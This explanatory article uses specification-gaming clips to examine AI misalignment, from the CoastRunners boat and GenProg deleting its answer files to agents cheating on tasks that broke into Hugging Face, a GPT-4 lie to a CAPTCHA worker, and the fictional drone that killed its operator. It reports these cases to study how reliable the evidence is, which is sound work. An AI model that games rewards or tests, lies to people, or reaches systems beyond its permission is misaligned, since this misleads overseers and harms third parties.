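# Specification gaming clips as popular illustrations of AI misalignment

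## Specification gaming and the boat that circled for points

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an AI system's objective without achieving what its designers intended. Researchers have shared examples for years, and they spread easily because a few seconds of video or a two-line anecdote is enough to show a machine scoring highly at a task while plainly failing at it. Writers on AI safety use these clips to introduce misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues or does and what its designers or users want. Some viewers conclude that the problem is real and already here, while others see a funny bug in a computer game. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on what happened in each case.

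The best-known clip is a screen recording of a motorboat racing game played by a learning program, which OpenAI published in December 2016. The boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire. It did not finish the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players'. Ten years later the recording still appears in textbooks and speeches, and OpenAI has used it to help explain a break-in by its own AI agents.

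### How a program learns from a score

The boat's program, or agent, learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. A rule called the reward function turns the agent's behaviour into a number, which is the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The robot makes many attempts without being shown how to carry a mug, and training gradually shifts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) towards actions that led to more reward.

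Much of the appeal of letting an agent find its own method is that it can find one no person had thought of. Dharna and colleagues begin their collection with AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so unconventional that some Go players suspected an operator's mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won that game. The boat's behavior came from the same kind of search, but a high score in a boat race may not be what the designers want, whereas a win at Go is exactly what the designers of a Go program want.

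A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the real aim. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) call what the designer wants the ideal specification. They call the proxy the designer builds into the system the design specification, and what the system does the revealed specification. Suppose the designer wants a robot to move a mug across a room within a certain time and without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. Because the formula is a simplification, a robot could score well on it and still leave the designer unhappy.

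Specification gaming happens when a system meets the design specification but not the ideal one. Reward hacking is a narrower term for specification gaming in which a system trained on rewards exploits flaws in how developers score reward or success. Many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. Animals can game specifications too. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin stored its litter in a corner of the pool and tore off small pieces to get fish more often.

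Misalignment includes more than specification gaming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes both specification failures, where designers ask for the wrong thing, and generalization failures, where the request was right but the system learned to pursue something else. Many researchers call the second kind goal misgeneralization. The boat is one of the clearest filmed examples of a specification failure.

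### The CoastRunners experiment

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, told the story in a short 2016 post on the company's blog, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI had recently begun running experiments with Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents, and one of the games it used was a boat race called CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course.

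OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. The assumption was understandable because the targets stand along the route, so a player who follows the route will hit them, and a player who drives well will presumably hit more.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, which reappeared after a while. During training, it learned to time its circle to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. OpenAI reported that the loop earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course normally, and that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei did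 not report how many people had played or how practised they were.

In Rudner and Toner's terms, the ideal specification was to win the race, the design specification was the game's score, and the revealed specification was what the boat did, which was to go in circles while on fire. The design and revealed specifications matched very well. It is wrong to call the agent stupid, because it had learned to time its turns and was skilful by the only measure that training used.

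Rewarding the agent only for finishing, and not for hitting the targets, is often harder than it looks, because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Dharna and colleagues explain the difficulty with NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when this happens, but it happens so rarely that an agent with no other source of reward would practically never receive any. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game's score, which rises with smaller achievements such as killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, without making progress towards the amulet. Like the boat, these agents scored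 points without pursuing the intended goal, and the teams behind them had a good reason for using the score as a proxy.

Dharna and colleagues point out that using a game's built-in score was also standard practice in the field. They add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon on the map. The fault therefore lies in the combination of the reward function, the map's layout and the rule for when targets come back, so even a careful reader might not spot it from the reward function alone.

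### Why trial and error settles on the loop

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that a course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and that crossing the finish line ends the game. A clean race then earns 30 × 10 = 300 points. Suppose also that a boat in the lagoon hits 3 targets every 10 seconds, and that a game without a finish runs for 120 seconds. The boat completes 12 circuits at 30 points each, which makes 360. (All of these figures are made up. They reproduce the 20 percent gap of the real case and nothing else about it.)

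Now take a half-trained agent that sometimes loops and sometimes races. Let *p* be the share of games in which it loops, and suppose that it completes the course in all the others. Its average score is

360*p* + 300(1 − *p*) = 300 + 60*p*.

Increasing *p*, the probability that the agent loops, raises its average reward, because crossing the finish line affects the reward only by stopping the points. Training shifts the policy in whatever direction raises average reward, so *p* rises until the agent loops nearly every time.

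A real agent typically begins by steering more or less at random, rather than choosing between two complete plans, and now and then hits a target by luck. Imagine that the boat blunders through the lagoon in one early game and picks up 30 points, and that in another it stays there longer and picks up 60. Training makes the turns of the second game a little more likely, so in later games the boat turns a little more and hits a few more targets, which makes those turns more likely still. Each small step towards the loop earns points within seconds. Completing the course takes a long run of good steering, and the final stretch to the line earns no points. Finishing even gives up whatever the boat could have earned in the remaining seconds.

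Viewers see the fires and collisions as disasters, but the reward function has no penalty for them, so they lower the score only by wasting time. In the invented game, a boat that loses one circuit to a crash still scores 330 points, more than it would by racing. It would have to lose two circuits to drop to 300, the score for racing.

The result also depends on the length of the game and the size of any bonus for finishing. The loop earns 3 points a second, so it overtakes the clean race only after 100 seconds. In a 90-second game it would earn 270 points, and racing would score higher if the boat could finish in time. At the game's original length, a finishing bonus of more than 60 points would also make racing score higher. In a 240-second game the loop would earn 720 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 420. These details determine whether the score is a good stand-in for racing,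 but people have little reason to check them when choosing it.

Trial and error does not guarantee that an agent will find the highest score available. An agent that never entered the lagoon might well have learned to race. OpenAI would then have kept the faulty reward in its benchmark without noticing, and there would have been no clip.

### What Clark and Amodei claimed for it

The original post was restrained. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game" and used it to introduce a more general problem. They wrote that it is often hard or infeasible to capture exactly what we want an agent to do, so developers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. They said this often works well but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions, and that it violates the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable.

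Some proxies work well, a point that usually gets less attention than it deserves. Rudner and Toner note that many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced fastest have a good-enough proxy. Counting mistakes on a set of labelled pictures is a decent substitute for measuring how well a system recognises pictures in general. Predicting the next word of a text is a powerful, though far from perfect, substitute for giving sensible answers. Viewers of the boat clip would be wrong to conclude that proxies always fail.

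Besides greater care in writing reward functions, Clark and Amodei named three lines of research that might help.

- **Learning from demonstrations.** The agent imitates people instead of chasing a score. Since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so would the agent.
- **Human feedback.** People evaluate the agent's runs, or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept this agent from going round in circles.
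- **Transfer learning.** The agent trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward for the new one. Most racing games are about finishing, so the inferred reward might put finishing first.

They warned that these approaches could fail too. An agent that plays many racing games in which leaving the road carries a small penalty might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a setting where the stakes are higher. A neural network that infers rewards might also assign high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. Human feedback later became a standard part of training language models, and it introduced its own loopholes.

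### From blog post to teaching aid

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei's reaction on finding the behaviour: "I love this boat", and then, "It explains the safety problem". By the time of the speech, both men had left OpenAI and helped to found a rival company, Anthropic. Clark told the audience that he had loved the boat too. He asked whether it was any different from a language model that optimises some confusing reward function that correlates with being helpful, and answered that it was not. The comparison is fair in structure, since both systems train on a stand-in for what people want, but it leaves out the difference in scale, because a language model of 2025 could do far more than steer a boat, including write software.

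Humour was also part of the clip's appeal. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and hoped that their examples would draw attention to that problem as CoastRunners had to faulty rewards. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda praised the "cute videos" but found their online folder hard to navigate, and suggested cutting the best moments into clips of five or ten seconds. Nanda considered "how easily shareable and funny it was" a major strength of the CoastRunners clip. A funny clip can spread widely among people who never learn about the general problem it illustrates.

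One of the boat clip's more influential appearances was in a brief by Rudner and Toner, who gave it half a sentence next to a noughts-and-crosses program that won by crashing its opponent's software. They told policymakers not to dwell on such cases, writing that the simplest specification failures usually become obvious well before a system is deployed and that catching them is a job for engineers. They worried more about slow, subtle failures that show up only at scale, such as recommendation systems that learn to serve extremist material because it keeps some users watching.

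Teachers have found the boat recording convenient. Grey and Segerie use it as an animated figure in their chapter. Students using Broadview Press' *Case Study* on CoastRunners, a companion to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, have to consider how OpenAI might have designed the experiment differently and what the case implies for self-driving cars. James Meigs retold the episode in a commentary for the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists it as *Incident 65*.

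In 2026 writers began to present the boat as an early case in a longer history of reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with the boat and a couple of similar cases and ends with the coordinated cyberattacks of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made the same connection in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it named agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks by finding solutions online as a primary cause of the break-in. To show that reward hacking was not new, it reprinted the boat animation with a caption about an "infamous game-playing agent". In 2016 the company had presented the boat as an amusing hint of a problem that might grow.

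### What the retellings change

Most people know the boat from somebody's summary, and the summaries drift.

| Retelling | What it changes or adds | OpenAI's post of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and Segerie | The agent outscored "any human player" by collecting "powerups" | On average 20 percent above human players, by hitting targets |
| Rogero | The boat collects "powerups" | Three targets that reappear |
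| Dharna and colleagues; Broadview Press | CoastRunners is an Atari game | A game with a web interface |
| Rudner and Toner | The boat loops in a "harbor" | An isolated lagoon |
| Clark | One "high-score barrel" at the centre of the course | Three targets in the lagoon |
| Manhattan Institute | A player can win without crossing the finish line | People take finishing as the goal; no statement of how the game picks a winner |
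| AI Incident Database | A deployed system that allegedly "harmed OpenAI" | An experiment for an internal benchmark; no mention of harm |

Mistakes about whether the boat hit a barrel or a target, or about what kind of machine the game ran on, are trivial and shouldn't affect anyone's view of AI risk, but other slips change the meaning.

The claim that the agent outscored "any human player" treats an average as a maximum. Clark and Amodei compared the agent's typical score with the scores of human players, and separately with the highest score a boat can earn by completing the course normally. Neither comparison rules out a person who scored higher. Someone who had noticed the lagoon and cared only about points could have driven the same circle. The claim also turns a story about a score that did not measure racing into one about a machine with superhuman powers.

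The score was part of the game, and OpenAI adopted it, as Broadview Press and Dharna and colleagues correctly report. Listeners can also come away thinking that OpenAI designed the points, and the post's title, with its "faulty reward functions", rather encourages this. If OpenAI had invented the scoring for its agent, the obvious moral would be that it should have written a better rule, and the clip would be an anecdote about sloppy work. But the score was meant for human players, who understood without being told that they were in a race, and it stopped working when the player was an agent with no such understanding.

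The AI Incident Database overstates the danger of the boat case. Its entry carries a risk label about AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and places the failure after deployment. According to the page, software assigned both labels. A separate set of labels in the entry correctly classifies the case under "specification". The entry cites only one report, OpenAI's own blog post. Any count of the database's incidents will include this one, although the agent never left a research project and the worst outcome was that it did not finish a video game.

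Clark's version is the most curious, because Clark co-wrote the original 2016 post. In the speech, the boat sets itself on fire "so it could run over the high score barrel again", and is "willing" to keep burning as long as it gets its high score. In the post, the agent achieves its score *despite* catching fire. The fire was a by-product of careless driving, and "willing" is misleading because the agent's training rewarded points and ignored the condition of the boat.

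## Simulated robots, physics bugs and how far the stories can be trusted

The boat that circled for points kept to the rules of its game. In many other popular clips, a simulated creature or robot does something that should be physically impossible, such as speeding up with nothing to push it or pushing a ramp through a solid wall. The oldest of these date from 1994. They are easier to dismiss than the boat because the only fault seems to lie in the simulator. The evidence is also much stronger for some of them than for others.

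### How a simulator gives energy away

A simulator moves objects in small jumps rather than continuously. It takes the position and speed of every object, works out the forces, and advances everything by a short interval called the time step. Because it computes nothing between steps, a foot that is just above the floor at one step can be inside the floor at the next. Simulators commonly correct this by pushing overlapping bodies apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap.

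When a real floor pushes back on a foot, it can return no more energy than the foot used to press into it. A simulated foot can end up inside the floor without slowing down, so the push that forces it back out adds energy that the foot never lost.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. A 1-kilogram ball hits the floor at 2 metres a second in a simulator that ignores gravity and uses a time step of 10 milliseconds. The simulator pushes the ball out with 20 newtons for every millimetre of overlap with the floor. At each step, it calculates the ball's new position from its old speed, and its new speed from the old push.

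| Time | Position of the ball | Push from the floor | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | At the surface | 0 N | 2 m/s down |
| 10 ms | 20 mm inside the floor | 400 N | 2 m/s down |
| 20 ms | 40 mm inside the floor | 800 N | 2 m/s up |
| 30 ms | 20 mm inside the floor | 400 N | 10 m/s up |
| 40 ms | 80 mm above the floor | 0 N | 14 m/s up |

The ball leaves seven times as fast as it arrived, and its kinetic energy has risen from 2 joules to 98. A real ball would never leave faster than it arrived. Shorter time steps shrink the error. With a step of 1 millisecond the ball would leave at about 2.5 metres a second, and with 0.1 milliseconds at about 2.04. But a step a hundred times shorter needs a hundred times as many calculations, so people who build simulators accept some error.

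Most movements in a simulator never trigger a large physics error, but optimization finds and keeps the ones that do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidates with a fitness function, which serves as a reward function, then copy the best candidates with random changes. In one anecdote, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move over the ground. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator's correction threw them upwards, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

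As with the boat's loop, each small step towards the error raised the score. A slightly smaller creature got a stronger kick, travelled further and left more offspring. The score didn't depend on whether the energy came from a muscle or a miscalculation. To stop creatures exploiting the error, Cheney's team had to damp contact with the ground, raise the minimum size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

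Karl Sims had run into the same problem in 1994 with virtual creatures made of connected blocks. The first version of Sims's simulator used a simple calculation method, much like the one in the ball example, that became inaccurate for fast motion. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Jumping creatures launched themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code.

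Another of Sims's clips looks similar but has a different cause. Creatures scored on their average speed over ten simulated seconds evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, sometimes with a somersault. The physics was correct, but the fitness function rewarded falling, so Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed. Many popular clips described as "simulator bugs" also result from flaws in the fitness function.

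### Four later cases

GenProg, a tool for repairing faulty programs, shows that evolved software can game its tests just as evolved creatures can. A user writes a set of tests, and GenProg evolves changes to the faulty program, scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The resulting program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks.

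The brick-stacking robot comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and put it on another within 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress, so the team added smaller rewards for the earlier steps. Bringing the fingers to the first brick earned 0.125 and grasping it earned 0.25, compared with 1 for the stack. The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the paper calls "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

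The flip did not exploit a physics bug either, and a real arm could flip a real brick in the same way. Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, in a list of failures they met while designing the reward. Another agent on the list did not stack the bricks, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With better rewards and starting positions, the final agents completed the stack from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starts. DeepMind's own retelling in 2020 left out this result. It also said the reward was for the height of the brick's underside, which suggests that more height earned more reward, but the agent received a fixed amount for passing a height threshold.

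OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did exploit the physics of their simulator. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. Neither team was rewarded directly for touching the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to rearrange the playground to protect themselves. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the obstacles. Later, they used a ramp to get on top of a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter.

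OpenAI's explanation, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, is that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground. The hiders found a different bug. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it passed through the wall to where the seekers could not use it. In an early version of the playground, which had no outer boundary, the hiders grabbed a piece of wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The team then added boundaries and a penalty for straying outside. The objective was sound, since a seeker that surfed to the shelter really did find the hiders, but the agents broke unwritten rules about how bodies and ramps behave.

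The program that paused Tetris is older and involves no training by reward. Murphy (2013) described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. The software, which plays Nintendo games, takes a short recording of a person playing, finds places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the numbers tend to go up, and treats rising numbers there as winning. It then tries many sequences of button presses on a software copy of the console and chooses one that leads to good results by that measure.

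Murphy's program was terrible at Tetris. It dropped pieces almost anywhere, probably because each placed piece earns a few points, and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and stayed paused. It could press Start because Murphy's recording had used that button to get past the menus. Nobody had told the program to avoid losing, though Murphy joked that "the only winning move is not to play". In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames (some 17 seconds) until it found a promising future, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that the program counted pausing as slight progress because the number tracking the music kept rising.

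### Do simulator bugs matter outside simulators?

A sceptic can fairly object that the real world has no simulator bugs. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this objection in a 2020 blog post, using the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They granted that such cases seem amusing and of little relevance to real machines, but argued that the deeper fault was the designers' false assumption about the robot's environment, and that designers of real systems make assumptions too. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a traffic-routing system assume that the road network's software has no bugs or security holes. They thought that designers make most such assumptions without noticing, and would make more of them as tasks grew more complex.

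Specification gaming can also happen without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues include a 2002 case in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and had deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set its timing. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its signal drifting. It turned out to be a radio that used tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified waves from nearby computers. Those waves were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. Bird and Layzell had assumed that the board itself would generate any signal it put out.

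Another case involves a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a controller for one by reinforcement learning. Martin Riedmiller, who had also worked on the brick-stacking robot, later recalled that the controller kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose, which caused heavy mechanical strain. Nobody had thought to forbid this because no human engineer would have used the coils that way. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, and the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

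These two cases confirm DeepMind's main point, that an optimizer can exploit a false assumption in the physical world, but they don't show that the behavior in every clip could happen in reality. No real floor supplies free energy, so a creature that vibrates its way across a simulated floor would not move on a real one. Specialists caught both problems by looking at what the machine was doing. Neither case indicates how often a real system would go wrong unnoticed, and the traffic system was only hypothetical.

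Simulator bugs also matter in a more direct way that DeepMind's answer omits, because engineers use simulators to decide what to build. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. In the simulation, the aircraft hooked a cable, and the software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Some of them produced forces too large for the program to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a landing with no strain on the plane or pilot and gave it a perfect score. If anyone had installed that software on a ship, it would have applied the enormous force to a real aircraft, but Feldt became suspicious and found the error first.

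### Who saw it happen

Researchers passed many of these stories around by word of mouth before anyone wrote them down. Lehman and colleagues call that oral tradition "prone to error and outright loss". They asked researchers for first-hand accounts and received 90 submissions. They made the contributors of the chosen ones co-authors, so that someone was accountable for each story, and published the collection in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Dharna and colleagues list the source of each anecdote in their sequel. Of these, 16 are new to the collection, at least in part, and 10 come from the public record.

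The stories fall into roughly three grades of reliability. The best have a supporting publication with data, code or video. Others depend on the memory of someone who was there, and the weakest offer nothing that a reader could check.

| Story | Who tells it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* | Research paper and videos |
| Paused Tetris | Murphy | Paper, source code and videos |
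| Flipped brick | Popov and colleagues | Half a sentence in a paper, and a video |
| Carbon atoms in one place | William Punch, in Lehman and colleagues | A first-hand recollection |
| StarCraft agents that left the battlefield | Jakob Foerster, in Dharna and colleagues | A first-hand recollection |
| Roomba that drove backwards | Its unnamed owner | Three sentences |

A story can be true even if it comes from a strange setting. Murphy presented the Tetris program at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that, as Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* pointed out, prominently features spoof research. The paper is full of jokes, but it also states that "This work is 100% real", and the code is published, so doubters can run it.

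Recollections deserve some trust when the teller is named and witnessed the events. Punch had worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, the team asked why their physics model had allowed it. After a patch, the algorithm broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The general outline is very believable, though years of retelling may have polished the dialogue. Foerster's agents had to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Their rewards kept rising in training, but the researchers didn't notice until they watched them play that the agents were leaving the area where they had control, at which point the game's own software took over and fought for them.

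The Roomba story is also in the first person. Its owner wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to learn to get around without bumping into things, so he or she rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. The logic is sound and the behaviour quite likely, but the story as it circulates comes without a name, recording or training details. For anyone other than the owner it is hearsay, and it would be a mistake to offer it as proof that specification gaming happens in people's homes.

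### Why a long list gives no rate

The Roomba appears in the best-known catalogue of such cases, which Krakovna started in 2018. Her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* explains that examples were then scattered over several lists, including one by the writer Gwern Branwen. Krakovna merged them and added a form for readers to submit more. The catalogue was meant for behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By 2020 it had around 60 examples. Some later entries fit this definition poorly, such as one in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. Outsiders don't know how Microsoft trained or rewarded the chatbot, so they can't tell whether this was specification gaming.

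Even a list without errors could not show how common specification gaming is, because nobody counted the runs in which the agent did the task as intended. Sixty cases could come from 600 training runs, a rate of one in ten, or from 6 million, a rate of one in 100,000.

The selection is also far from random. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as "greatest hits", and Dharna and colleagues appealed for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". But many cases never reach any list, because researchers who find a loophole usually close it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggested a survey of how often researchers meet such surprises, but left it to future work.

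Similar results from separate teams are better evidence than a long list of examples. In 2015, researchers collecting gaits for a six-legged robot assumed that it could not walk without its feet touching the ground. Their evolutionary algorithm found a simulated gait in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues report that in 2024 another team removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over. The humanoid then fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The two teams used different robots and algorithms but found much the same trick, so it was probably not a fluke of one laboratory's code.

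### The drone that never existed

The most widely reported story of this kind turned out not to have happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When further training penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to call off strikes.

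The Society's write-up presented this as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied running such a simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

The drone makes a better story than any of the real cases, with a score, a loophole, a failed patch and a death. But in the real cases, researchers set up a score and the outcome surprised them. Whoever imagined the drone also decided what it would do, so the story is evidence only of what a well-placed officer found plausible.

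Other exaggerations begin with a real event. In 2023 some press reports said that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and had lied about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues compared these reports with the testers' own account. The testers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account used to do it and typed in the model's messages. The model did come up with the lie itself, claiming to have a vision impairment. A careful retelling can therefore say that the model lied, but not that it planned the whole scheme by itself.

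Errors like these make the real cases somewhat less credible. Most people hear about the flipped brick and the drone in the same form, as two or three sentences about a machine, its points and a loophole. Someone who has learned that the drone was imaginary has good reason to wonder whether the brick was too, and few people will look up a robotics paper to check. A speaker who wants a military example could use Feldt's aircraft, which is less dramatic than the drone but comes from a real experiment.

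## What a clip can and cannot establish about misalignment

Even a well-documented clip, accurately retold, shows one system doing one thing. Speakers who use clips to warn about AI usually have a much longer argument in mind, which they seldom spell out. It has five premises:

1. The system optimized the objective its designers gave it.
2. That objective differed from what the designers wanted.
3. Gaps of this kind are normal, not freak cases.
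4. They persist or get worse as systems become more capable.
5. With enough capability and reach, such a system will cause severe harm.

The boat recording and OpenAI's description of the reward together prove the first two premises for one agent in one game. They only suggest the other three, so a viewer who accepts the whole argument after watching the boat got those three from somewhere else.

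### Evidence for the remaining premises

A list of clips doesn't show how often rewards differ from what people want. To show that such gaps are normal, researchers would have to study systems that weren't picked for their failures, or give a general reason to expect gaps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The reward for DeepMind's brick-stacking arm is an example, since the team rewarded grasping only as a step towards a stack. This argument makes imperfect rewards likely, but many proxies are good enough for their purpose, so it doesn't show how often the imperfections matter.

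A clip shows one system at one level of ability, so it can't establish that gaps persist or worsen as systems become more capable. To test that, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger systems the same task with the same loophole and see which exploit it more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process.

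Severe harm depends on what a system can do and what it can reach, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses under the heading of means. Showing that a model cannot carry out a harmful plan is some evidence of safety, but only if the model is not deliberately underperforming in tests and extra tools would not supply the missing ability. The boat could do nothing outside its game, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on their tasks reached another company's systems. Their break-in is evidence that gaming can cause harm outside a test, though the harm was far smaller than the catastrophes many speakers have in mind.

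No experiment can settle the last premise directly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that researchers can't ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be civilisation-wide, so they must rely on sparse and indirect evidence. Outsiders may seldom check that evidence. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check still reaches only 27.8 percent.

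### Illustration and evidence

A clip can help someone grasp a concept without giving them evidence for the argument. Even a fictional example can do this. The imaginary drone that killed its operator illustrates specification gaming very clearly, but gives no reason to think that a real drone would do the same.

This distinction came up in December 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents and briefs policymakers about them, had published a fundraising appeal on 18 December. Readers were arguing about Palisade's demonstration that language models sometimes cheat at chess. One commenter, who took no position on Palisade itself, suggested that speakers may use examples to cross "referential" distance but not "evidential/inferential" distance.

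Referential distance separates a speaker from a listener who doesn't yet know what the speaker is talking about. An example that helps the listener understand the idea lets them start discussing the claim, even if the speaker thinks the example is imperfect. Evidential distance remains when the listener understands the claim but doubts it. An example that the speaker chose because it is easy to understand gives that listener little reason to stop doubting. The commenter allowed using imperfect examples to explain a claim, but was unsure even about that and called it "very fraught".

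The boat clip is excellent for showing people what specification gaming is. For viewers who believe that AI systems always do what their designers meant, it is also conclusive evidence that they don't, because one counterexample is enough. But it is nearly useless for settling a dispute between researchers who know that specification gaming happens and disagree about whether it will matter in ten years.

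The same commenter warned speakers against overselling. Someone might later patch the fault on display and announce "look we solved alignment", and speakers who replied that the real danger was elsewhere would face accusations of moving the goalposts. The commenter was writing about deceptive demonstrations, but an honest clip carries some of the same risk. A large enough bonus for finishing could have made racing score higher than the boat's loop. Anyone who thought the loop itself was the problem could then have concluded that it was solved.

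### Evidence that somebody went looking for

Striking anecdotes have misled a research field before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers recorded such feats without asking whether they could have happened by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" only repeated a request for an orange.

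Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, ask AI researchers to use control conditions and to state which more mundane explanation a study has to rule out. They want better evidence because they think the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

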